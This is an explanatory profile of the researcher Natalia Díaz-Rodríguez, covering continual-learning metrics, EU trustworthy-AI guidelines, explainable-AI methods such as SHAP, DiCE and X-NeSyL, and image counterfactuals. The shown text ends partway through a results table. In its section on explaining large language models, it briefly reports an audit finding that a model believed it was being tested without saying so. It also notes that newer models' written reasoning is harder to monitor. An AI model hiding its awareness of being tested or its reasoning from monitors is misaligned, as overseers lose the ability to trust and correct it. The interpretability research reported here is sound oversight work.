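# Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez on explainable AI, trustworthy AI and the path from ethics principles to regulation

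## Who is Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez, and what is trustworthy AI?

Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez is a Spanish computer scientist who works on explainable and trustworthy AI at the University of Granada. She belongs to DaSCI, a data science and computational intelligence institute shared by the universities of Granada, Jaén and Córdoba. She is best known for two long papers with many coauthors. The first is a 2020 survey of explainable AI, meaning methods that make a model's functioning clear to a particular audience. The second, "Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" (2023), explains how ethical principles could lead to systems that people can audit. "Trustworthy AI" is the European Union's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. She wrote nearly all her papers with others, so their claims are as much her coauthors' as her own.

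### Career

She earned a double doctorate in 2015 from the University of Granada and Åbo Akademi University in Turku, Finland. Her thesis, *Semantic and Fuzzy Modelling for Human Behaviour Recognition in Smart Spaces*, is about using sensors in a room to recognise what the person in it is doing. She intended this for uses such as helping elderly people live independently and monitoring rehabilitation remotely.

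The system has two layers. A machine-learning layer takes data from a Kinect, Microsoft's depth camera, and identifies short actions. The layer above it is an ontology, a formal specification of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them, with rules that combine short actions into a whole activity. The ontology is fuzzy, meaning a statement can be true to a degree, so a missing sensor reading or a step done in an unusual order weakens a conclusion without ruling it out. In *A fuzzy ontology for semantic modelling and recognition of human behaviour* (2014), Díaz Rodríguez, Pegalajar Cuéllar and colleagues had already proposed such an ontology for vague, incomplete and uncertain knowledge.

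She tested the thesis system on CAD-120, a public set of recordings in which four people carry out ten household activities. In her English abstract she reports accuracies of 90.1% for short actions and 91.1% for whole activities. Her longer Spanish summary, however, gives the same two figures as recall, the share of true cases that the system catches, and the one for whole activities assumes that the camera layer makes no mistakes. With the camera layer's real output, the system reached 84.1% accuracy on whole activities. Adding a new activity requires new rules but no retraining. Experts must write those rules by hand, which she says takes considerable labour.

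She has remained interested in neural-symbolic learning, which combines learned perception with written-down knowledge, ever since. In a 2017 interview for SciLogs' *6 out of 200*, she said a 2014 seminar on the subject got her hooked on AI. At the time of the interview, she was a postdoctoral researcher at the engineering school ENSTA ParisTech, working on DREAM, a European project on robot learning. Its robots had to learn tasks as simple as pushing a button, with as little human supervision as possible, and then reuse what they had learned on other tasks.

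She returned to Granada after eleven years abroad. In a press interview from around that time, listed on her *Media* page, she predicts that AI products will come with a leaflet, as medicines do. In 2022 the BBVA Foundation awarded her a Leonardo grant for a project on explainable AI as an interface for auditing algorithms (Universidad de Granada, *Tres investigadores de la UGR obtienen becas Leonardo*, 2022). The project concerns tools for verifying that AI systems are ethical, legal and respectful of fundamental rights. She told a newspaper at the time that explainability "is a means that leads to" trustworthy AI.

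Spain's Royal Academy of Engineering gave its 2024 Juan López de Peñalver prize, for researchers under 40, to Díaz-Rodríguez and Rubén Tolosana, who works on biometric recognition and deepfake detection. According to DaSCI's *Natalia Díaz, awarded by the Royal Academy of Engineering* (2025), she won for using AI to recognise environments, and for her publications and contracts with industry. The work on recognising environments is closer to her thesis than to the papers on explanation and ethics that most people now read.

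### Continual learning and the problem of forgetting

During her years in robotics, she produced a body of work on continual learning, which means training a model on a sequence of tasks or data without losing what it learned earlier. Standard training avoids this forgetting by shuffling all the data together, so that every kind of example appears throughout. A robot can't do that because its data arrives in order, for example from the kitchen first and the corridor later.

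Suppose a neural network learns task A and then trains only on task B. At each step, the training procedure, gradient descent, changes the network's weights to reduce errors on B. Nothing protects the weights that A depended on, so performance on A drops, sometimes to almost nothing. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the weights would prevent it, but then the network could not learn B. The tension between retaining old tasks and learning new ones is called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

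*Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2019), a survey that Díaz-Rodríguez co-wrote and *Information Fusion* published in 2020, lists the situations in which the obvious remedy of storing everything and retraining from scratch fails. The owner of a model may have discarded the old data or lost the right to use it, for instance because someone invoked the right to erasure in European data protection law. The device may be too small to hold the data or repeat the training. The task may also change without notice, so that the learner has to detect the change before it can protect what it has already learned.

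They sort the remedies into four families, and each has a cost:

- Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. After several tasks the penalties can pile up until the model has no room left to learn.
- Rehearsal keeps some old examples and mixes them into later training. The memories do not degrade, but the store of raw data takes up space and is bad for privacy.
- Generative replay trains a second model to produce imitations of the old data. Such models are often unstable, and an error in one round carries into the next.
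- Architectural methods change the structure of the network itself, for example by adding parts for new tasks. The authors recommend that the number of parameters grow no faster than linearly.

Most working systems mix these. Robots seem the natural place to use them, since a robot has little memory and limited power and cannot go back to relearn what it missed. Yet Lesort and colleagues found that most of the research used static image collections or simulations. Robots break, need recharging, and often need a person to put them back in the starting position after a failed attempt. The survey ends with ten recommendations for anyone proposing a method, including testing on more than two tasks, not assuming unlimited memory, and reporting many measures of performance instead of one.

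### Measuring more than forgetting

The last of those recommendations came from an earlier paper, *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*. In it, Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018) objected that researchers had no agreed way to evaluate continual learning and looked almost exclusively at forgetting. By that standard, a method that stores all the data and retrains for a week would look excellent because it forgets nothing, even though it would be useless on a small robot.

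Their measures start from a table of test results. Write R(i, j) for the model's accuracy on task j just after it has finished training on task i, and N for the number of tasks. Accuracy is the average of all results on tasks the model has already met:

A = Σ R(i, j) ÷ [N(N + 1)/2], summed over all pairs with i ≥ j

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on an old task, compared with the moment the model had just learned it:

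BWT = Σ [R(i, j) − R(j, j)] ÷ [N(N − 1)/2], summed over all pairs with i > j

A negative value means forgetting. A positive one means that later learning improved earlier skills. Here is an invented case with three tasks.

| After training on | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Task 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

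The six results on or below the diagonal add up to 4.50, so A = 4.50 ÷ 6 = 0.75. Task 1 has lost 0.20 after the second round of training and 0.30 after the third, and task 2 has lost 0.10, so backward transfer (BWT) is −0.60 ÷ 3 = −0.20.

Earlier work had averaged only the bottom row, which here gives 0.70. If accuracy on task 1 instead fell to 0.30 after the second round and recovered to 0.60 by the end, the bottom row and its average would stay the same, but A would fall to 0.68 and BWT to −0.33. For anyone who has to rely on the robot between the second and third rounds, the temporary drop in accuracy matters more than the final average.

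The paper splits backward transfer into two scores between 0 and 1, "remembering" (1 minus the amount forgotten, so 0.80 in the first version of the example) and "positive backward transfer". Forward transfer is the average of the results above the diagonal, which are for tasks the model has not yet trained on. Three more measures cover resource use. Model size efficiency falls as the network grows beyond its size after the first task. Samples storage size efficiency falls as the method stores more old examples. Computational efficiency compares the arithmetic in one forward and backward pass over the training data with the arithmetic the method needed. A weighted sum can combine all seven measures into one score for ranking.

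Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they fed to a network ten classes at a time. The naïve strategy keeps training on each new set of classes, while the cumulative strategy retrains from scratch on all the classes so far. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) and Synaptic Intelligence (SI) are regularisation methods. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep its old outputs while it learns new classes. Higher is better in every column, and the last column shows the score when accuracy carries 40% of the weight.

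| Strategy | Accuracy | Remembering | Model size | Sample storage | Computation | Score, equal weights | Score, accuracy at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.514 | 0.553 |
| Cumulative | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.513 | 0.622 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.489 | 0.645 |
| SI | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.486 | 0.637 |
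| LwF | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.577 | 0.655 |

The separate columns are useful to a robot builder because they show that the cumulative strategy is the most accurate but needs more storage and computation. The single score is much less reliable. With equal weights, the strategy that makes no effort to prevent forgetting comes second of five, ahead of two methods designed to prevent it; with accuracy weighted at 40%, it comes last. LwF leads either way, but much of the ranking below it depends on the choice of weights. The paper partly concedes this, describing the score as optional and most meaningful where a community has agreed on what to value. Forward transfer, which the table leaves out, was 0.10 for all five strategies, so it didn't help to compare them. CIFAR-100 is also one of the datasets that the later survey tells researchers to move beyond.

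Both papers are now dated, but the problems they described persisted for some time. *Reviewing continual learning from the perspective of human-level intelligence* (2021) still found no consensus on metrics and an almost exclusive focus on forgetting. Some later work does measure resources. *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World* (2024), a benchmark for detecting defects in images, reports memory and training time alongside accuracy and forgetting. Researchers still disagree in 2026 about how to measure forgetting. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) proposes six measures that track a model's declining confidence in the right answer before its accuracy drops.

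### The European guidelines of 2019

While she was working on robots, the European Commission had a group of experts drawing up a much broader standard for judging AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) rest on three pillars. AI should be lawful, complying with the laws that apply to it. It should be ethical, respecting ethical principles and values. And it should be robust, both technically and in its social environment, because a well-meant system can still do damage. From these the group derived seven requirements:

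1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: data are protected and of good quality, and only those with a legitimate reason have access.
4. Transparency: people can trace how the system reached a decision, get an explanation suited to them, and know that they are dealing with an AI.
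5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible to people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and is sustainable.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, others can audit the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

Accuracy appears only once in all this, as one item within the second requirement. The 2018 paper similarly treats accuracy as only part of what a system should be judged on. This link is an interpretation, since Díaz-Rodríguez and her coauthors wrote nothing about ethics or trust in 2018, and the criteria they added to accuracy mostly measured the engineering resources a system uses.

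The parallel is also limited because human agency has no unit of measurement comparable to the bits in a memory. And a weighted sum lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad one on another. The expert group ruled this out for its pillars by calling each one "necessary but not sufficient" in the passage that The IT Law Wiki reproduces, so an accurate and efficient system that breaks the law is not trustworthy.

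The group offered less guidance on the law. As the lawyer Julianne Hughes-Jennett pointed out in *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, its guidance concentrates on the ethical and robust pillars. To help organisations apply the requirements, the group ran a pilot in 2019 and in July 2020 released the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Developers and deployers use this checklist to assess their own systems, so it doesn't provide an independent check. DaSCI's page on trustworthy AI describes the development of auditing tools, motivated by the need to comply with the seven requirements and with the EU AI Act, the law that followed.

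## What does it mean for an AI system to be explainable?

The European guidelines call for explanations suited to the people who receive them. In 2019, researchers did not agree on what such an explanation was or what it was for. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 publications and found almost no full agreement among them on the goals of an explainable model.

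Their own definition starts from the dictionary, where an explanation is the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear. Which details count as reasons and whether the result is clear both depend on the audience, so they call an AI explainable, "given an audience", if it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

In an invented example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns €1,900 a month and missed two payments last year. She wants to know what would have changed the decision, so the bank might tell her that the model would have approved the loan if she earned €2,200 a month. The developer wants to know whether the model bases its decisions on sensible factors. A chart of how much each input contributed would help, particularly if it showed that her postcode counted for more than her income. The regulator wants to know whether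 the bank discriminates, which requires comparing refusal rates across groups and checking whether an input such as postcode stands in for a characteristic that the bank is not allowed to use.

These explanations can't replace each other. The chart would mean little to the applicant, and the sentence about €2,200 doesn't show how the bank treats anyone else.

By this definition, even a simple model may need explaining. A statistician can read a linear regression directly, but a layperson may need a chart. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mention an experiment in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies (such as "12 people in 100"), although the model was equally simple in both conditions.

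The definition has two weaknesses. First, nobody can measure explainability by examining the model alone, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that the field had no general metric for it. Second, the definition requires an explanation to be clear but does not require it to be true, although they warn elsewhere that an explanation must be simple enough for its audience without misrepresenting the model. Much of the later criticism of explainable AI is about explanations that are clear but false.

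### Models that people can read directly

The survey divides the field into models that are transparent in themselves and techniques for explaining the rest. It has three levels of transparency, which a decision tree for loans can illustrate:

- A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it unaided. A tree with four yes-or-no questions qualifies.
- It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately, even though there are too many to hold in mind at once. A tree with 300 branches, all using plain inputs such as income, is decomposable.
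- It is algorithmically transparent if mathematical analysis can show how it gets from input to output. If the 300 branches used complicated formulas built from dozens of variables, this is all that would be left.

Every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

Six kinds of model can reach the top level: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule-based systems, nearest-neighbour methods (which classify a case by the most similar earlier cases), generalised additive models (which add up a separate curve for each input) and Bayesian networks. The fuzzy rules in Díaz-Rodríguez's thesis belong in this group too. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues consider fuzzy rules easier to understand than ordinary ones because fuzzy rules describe imprecise quantities in words.

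A model's type doesn't determine which of the three properties it has, though. A rule-based system with thousands of rules is not simulatable, while a neural network with a single artificial neuron is. Ordinary neural networks have none of the three properties. Neither do ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees, even if each tree is readable on its own.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

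For models like these, developers need post-hoc explanations, which a separate technique produces after training. The survey sorts these explanations into six families. The examples in the table all concern the refused loan.

| Family | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sentences or symbols that describe the model's reasons | "Refused mainly because of two missed payments" |
| Visualisation | A picture of the model's behaviour | A curve of predicted risk against income, with the applicant marked on it |
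| Local explanation | An account that holds only for similar cases | For people earning about €1,900, missed payments decide most outcomes |
| Explanation by example | Representative cases from the data | Three earlier applicants with nearly the same record |
| Simplification | A simpler model that imitates the original | Five rules that give the same answer as the network 95% of the time |
| Feature relevance | A score for each input | Missed payments added 14 points of risk, income 10 |

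The families overlap. LIME, one of the best-known techniques, is both a simplification and a local explanation. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.

Díaz-Rodríguez later directed a practical tutorial on such techniques, which ACM Computing Surveys accepted in 2024. An earlier version, Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques applied on Biomedical use case*, pairs each method with a worked example and code that readers can adapt. One of the methods is SHAP, which produces feature relevance scores like those in the last row of the table. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. The score for input i is

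φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], summed over every set S of the other inputs

where M is the number of inputs and f(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. In words, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the prediction moves when input i arrives.

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and missed payments. It predicts a 10% risk of default with neither, 16% with income alone, 20% with missed payments alone, and 34% with both. Income adds 6 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 10. Missed payments add 10 or 18, so their score is 14. The two scores add up to 24, the rise from 10% to 34%.

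The number of sets to try grows from four with two inputs to over a million with twenty, so the software usually takes a random sample. A faster exact version exists for models built from trees. Bennetot and colleagues also point out that SHAP describes the model's inner functioning without comparing it with an expert's interpretation. A psychiatrist might read the scores and find that the model relies on the wrong things.

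The guide's other method for tables of data, DiCE, produces counterfactual explanations, like the sentence about €2,200. It searches for several altered versions of a case that would flip the model's output and that are close to the original but different from one another. Bennetot and colleagues tried it on a model for diagnosing bipolar disorder. The model gave a patient aged 45–49 a 28% probability of the disorder. Changing the age to 50–54 and the second score on a depression scale from 25 to 21.2 raised the probability to 64%. Changing the age to 65–69 and the same score to 20.5 raised it to 52%.

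They conclude that the diagnosis would have been positive if the patient had been older. But the depression score also changed in both versions, so the example can't show that age was responsible. This is a small slip in a teaching example, but it shows that even people who write guides to these techniques can read more into an explanation than it contains.

### How to judge an explanation

Díaz-Rodríguez also co-authored a larger review in 2023, *What we know and what is left to attain Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Ali and colleagues), which covered 410 articles published between 2016 and 2022. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025), the review is organised along four axes: explaining the data, explaining the model, post-hoc explanation, and evaluating the explanations. Each axis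 comes with a set of questions, and a case study shows how to apply the scheme.

Starting with the data adds a step that most surveys skip, as Paterakis and colleagues found when they compared them. If the bank had hardly any self-employed people in its records, that might explain a bad refusal better than anything inside the model.

The fourth axis addresses the problem that the earlier survey had left to the community. Ali and colleagues collected the available metrics, but two years later Paterakis and colleagues still found no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. This is partly because the obvious measures assess different things. A developer can count how often a five-rule imitation of a neural network agrees with the network. For a paragraph of text, it is easiest to measure whether readers liked it. The 2020 survey recommends assessing satisfaction, along with people's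 understanding of the model, their trust in it and their performance when using it. But an applicant could be entirely satisfied with an explanation that has nothing to do with why the model refused her.

### Should high-stakes decisions rely on black boxes at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She reasoned that an explanation that agreed with the black box in every case would be equivalent to it and make it unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong for one loan applicant in ten, a loan officer can't tell whether it is wrong for a particular applicant.

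She also denied that interpretability usually costs accuracy. One of her examples was a model made up of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. It predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use.

On accuracy, the 2020 survey is closer to Rudin than its emphasis on post-hoc methods might suggest. Its introduction asserts a trade-off between performance and transparency, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later limit this to problems where the underlying relationship is complex, the data cover a wide range of cases, and there are enough data to train a complex model. Where the data are well structured and the inputs are good, they say, complex models are not necessarily more accurate. They also cite guidelines that recommend considering interpretable models first. An interpretable model seems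 suited to a loan application, which has a few dozen meaningful inputs, but not to a chest X-ray, where no single pixel is meaningful by itself.

They disagree with Rudin about what to do when a black box does perform better. They would allow it, supplemented by explanations and a check on its effects on safety and fairness. This works only if the explanations are reliable, and some of the research in their survey gives reason to doubt that they are. One team found that most feature relevance methods for neural networks violated two basic conditions, one of which is that two networks with identical behaviour should get identical explanations. Another found that several methods failed to produce the correct explanation for simple linear networks, where it is known from theory. A third showed that post-hoc techniques can generate fair-looking explanations for an unfair model.

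Rudin's argument applies only partly to counterfactuals. Anyone with access to the model can enter an income of €2,200 and see whether it approves the loan, so a counterfactual can be exactly true. But many can be true at once, and somebody has to choose which to give. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a bank that tells an applicant she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. The bank doesn't tell her that changing only her gender would also have been enough.

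Cherry-picking is one of seven faults on their list. An explanation may also be unfaithful, for instance by naming job stability as a reason when the model doesn't use it. It may be unstable, as when SHAP draws a different random sample and identifies different inputs as important. It may also be irrelevant, incoherent, unnecessary or too revealing. These faults can lead to bad decisions, leaks of private data and waste. In one of their examples, a card company explains every transaction that it did *not* flag as fraud. At one cent each for 100 million transactions a day, the company would spend a million dollars daily on explanations that customers don't want.

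These are illustrations, and Martens and colleagues do not measure how often such problems occur. Switching to readable models would not solve every problem on the list. It would deal with unfaithful explanations, because the model would be its own explanation, and it would make a rule about gender hard to hide. But it would worsen the problem of revealing too much, because a fraudster who can read the rules can stay just within them.

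Like Díaz-Rodríguez and her coauthors, Martens and colleagues think a good explanation has to fit the recipient, specifically the recipient's mental model of how things work. Yet they warn that a doctor may follow bad advice from an AI simply because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believes. Tailoring an explanation to its audience makes it easier to understand, but can also make a mistake easier to accept. The 2020 definition includes the condition "given an audience", but it also needs to require that the explanation be faithful to the model.

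This is consistent with what Díaz-Rodríguez has said in her own name. She implied that explainability was not enough when she called it a means to trustworthy AI, and the survey states that explainable AI "does not suffice on its own" without principles such as privacy and fairness. In DaSCI's *UGR coordinates a manual on explainable artificial intelligence to improve transparency* (2024), she also says that explanations are sometimes unsatisfactory or hard to validate, for example because they don't use the language of the expert who has to read them. Her own research has tried to address this with X-NeSyL, a method that builds expert knowledge into the model.

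### Can anyone explain a large language model?

In the same announcement she wondered how good it would be if ChatGPT could put into words what a model has learned. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have since built something close to that in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that encode its internal state as it works. They train one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary language, and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both copies receive a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original.

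The reconstruction step provides a check that earlier text explanations lacked, because the second copy cannot recover the numbers from a description that leaves out too much. The check is incomplete because training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, and the two copies could in principle come to give words meanings that only they share. In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods.

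Such tools matter more because a simpler source of explanations, the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, is becoming less dependable. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

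Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, component by component. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, although Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

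In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make the neurons unreadable one by one. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

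If Cammarata is right, large models are much closer to being decomposable than almost anyone assumed in 2020. They would still not be simulatable, because no one can follow trillions of parameters through a calculation, even if each neuron is clear. Anyone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer would still have to rely on a summary written by a person or another model.

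## How well do her methods explain models and find bias?

Díaz-Rodríguez's most developed method for explaining a model is X-NeSyL, short for "explainable neural-symbolic learning". It changes the model itself, unlike post-hoc techniques, so that the model has to classify an image from parts an expert could name. Further training then discourages the model from using those parts in ways the expert would reject.

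### Recognising a building by its parts

In *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021) tested the method on MonuMAI, a collection of 1,092 photographs of historic façades. Most came from a smartphone app that the University of Granada offers to the public. Art experts labelled each façade as Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque, and marked 4,583 architectural elements of 14 kinds, such as horseshoe arches and broken pediments. A knowledge graph based on art historians' expertise links each element to the styles it is typical of. For example, it links horseshoe arches only to the Hispanic-Muslim style, but rounded arches to both Renaissance and Baroque.

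The method has five steps:

1. An object detector finds the elements in a photograph and gives each a probability. Adding these up produces 14 numbers, one per kind of element. Two horseshoe arches with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.7.
2. A small neural network predicts the style from the 14 numbers alone. The detector and this network together are called EXPLANet.
3. SHAP calculates how much each element contributed to the score for each style.
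4. The software compares these contributions with the knowledge graph. Write K for the graph's entry (1 if the element is typical of the style, −1 if not) and S for the SHAP score. The mismatch for a detected element is −K × S, or zero if that is negative.
5. The mismatch makes the detector's errors count for more in training. In the simplest version, the software multiplies them by 1 plus the mismatch.

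Suppose the detector reports a pointed arch, a Gothic element, on a Baroque façade, and the arch adds 0.2 to the score for Baroque. Then K is −1, the mismatch is 0.2, and the detector's error counts 1.2 times as much. This correction makes sense if the arch isn't there. But if the arch is real and the classifier wrongly counts it towards Baroque, the penalty still falls on the detector, because Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues did not try penalising the classifier.

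To measure agreement with experts, they draw a second graph for each test photograph. It links an element to a style if the element's presence raised the score for that style, or if its absence lowered it. They then count the links that conflict with the expert graph, so a lower count means closer agreement. In one of their examples, a faintly detected trefoil arch slightly raised the score for Renaissance, which counts as one wrong link because the experts class trefoil arches as Gothic.

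| Model | Accuracy | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|
| Expert graph applied to detected elements, no trained classifier | 54.8% | – |
| MonuNet, an earlier network designed for phones | 83.1% | – |
| ResNet-101, a standard image classifier | 84.9% | – |
| EXPLANet, no penalty | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| EXPLANet, linear penalty per region | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| EXPLANet, linear penalty per photograph | 87.2% | 0.55 |
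| EXPLANet, exponential penalty per region | 88.6% | 1.16 |
| EXPLANet, exponential penalty per photograph | 88.6% | 1.09 |
| EXPLANet with a different detector, no penalty | 90.4% | 0.86 |

On these photographs, the linear penalty per photograph improved agreement with experts without reducing accuracy. It cut wrong links by about 40%, and accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.2%. That rise amounts to a single photograph, because the test set is a fifth of the collection, about 218 photographs. The exponential penalties gave higher accuracy but worse agreement, so choosing between the versions involves a trade-off. The largest gain in accuracy came from replacing the detector, without any expert penalty.

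The expert graph probably performed poorly by itself in part because Renaissance and Baroque share three elements. These make up 43% of all the marked elements and can't help tell the two styles apart.

The same problem was worse on PASCAL-Part, a second collection of 1,448 images showing 20 kinds of object. Its graph gives cars and buses the same seven parts, and uses one label for the legs of people and sheep. ResNet-101 classified 87.2% of the images correctly, and EXPLANet 82.4%. Adding the linear penalty per photograph lowered accuracy to 80.3% and barely changed the number of wrong links, from 0.45 to 0.42. X-NeSyL therefore seems to suit domains where experts have already worked out which parts distinguish which wholes. Someone also has to write the graph, as with the rules in her thesis.

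The measure of agreement relies on the same graph and SHAP scores as the penalty, so a better score shows only that the training did what it was designed to do. It doesn't show that an art historian would find the explanations better, and the experiments didn't test this with any art historians. The measure also ignores the size of a contribution, so a trivial wrong link counts as much as a decisive one.

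*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) considers such models interpretable by design when the symbolic reasoning is simple enough and the learned symbols mean what people take them to mean. EXPLANet partly meets this standard. A user can see from the 14 numbers that the detector has mistaken a window for an arch. But the expert graph is used only during training, and the finished model's predictions need not follow it. The same overview considers it an advantage to keep the symbolic part explicit, because people can then still inspect the reasoning when the model is in use.

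### Counterfactuals for images

Useful counterfactuals are harder to produce for images than for loan applications. Changing a few pixels can flip a classifier's output without any visible difference, which may help an attacker but doesn't give a person an explanation. Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues argue in *On generating trustworthy counterfactual explanations* (2024) that a good counterfactual has to balance several aims. Their 2022 preprint, *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, lists three. The altered image should look realistic, differ little from the original, and change the model's output a lot.

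The method uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, makes images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. In the experiment on faces, the search starts with a photograph and a list of numbers for attributes such as hair colour, glasses and smiling. It makes 100 random changes to the list, and the generator redraws the face for each one. The method then measures each face's plausibility by the discriminator's output, the intensity of the change by how much the list changed, and the effect on the classifier under audit by how far its output moved. An evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates the better lists over 50 generations, producing about 5,000 candidates in all.

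The method discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on all three aims and better on at least one. The user gets a range of images, some realistic and some extreme. Nobody has to decide beforehand how much weight to give each aim, which was the difficulty with the single score in the continual-learning paper.

Del Ser and colleagues audited six classifiers. They tested one, which distinguished men from women with 98% accuracy, on a photograph of the actor Viggo Mortensen. The counterfactuals that shifted its output most towards "woman" gave him long blonde hair, while the most plausible ones tended to add glasses or a smile. Small changes with a large effect generally looked unrealistic. The team counted the training images and found that most faces combining these attributes belonged to women, so the data gave the classifier a statistical basis for associating the attributes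 with being female.

The other experiments also pointed to the training data. A footwear classifier was very sensitive to colour. For a handwritten-digit classifier, the search produced digits with missing pieces, probably because the training set contained few incomplete digits. When the researchers added a class of partly erased digits and repeated the search, the counterfactuals no longer looked like digits, which suggests that the new class had filled this gap in the training data.

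Each experiment started from one randomly chosen image, so the experiments demonstrate the method but can't show how often it finds a real bias. Del Ser and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals agree with human knowledge, but they judged this themselves by looking at the pictures. The generator also learned from the same collection of celebrity faces as the classifier, so some of the associations in the altered images could come from the generator instead of the classifier.

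The conflict between small changes and realistic ones arises in other set-ups too. *CountARFactuals* (2024), which uses a different kind of model, also warns that requiring counterfactuals to stay close to the original may make them unrealistic.

### Asking a model to explain itself

Both methods need data labelled with either parts or attributes. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, needs neither kind of label because a user can ask it for reasons. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper with Díaz-Rodríguez as the last author, tested how asking for reasons affects accuracy.

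They showed four models one or five labelled examples of each of two, three or four classes, and then a new image to classify. The images came from standard collections of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. In the first of five conditions the model gave only a label. In the others it also had to give an explanation, in increasingly formal terms. The most formal was a set of axioms in description logic, a language for defining concepts that software can check for consistency. The experiment came to 2,080 runs, with these accuracies:

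| The model gives | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% |
| A label and a short explanation | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| A label and a list of visual features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| A label and if–then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
| A label and logical axioms | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% |

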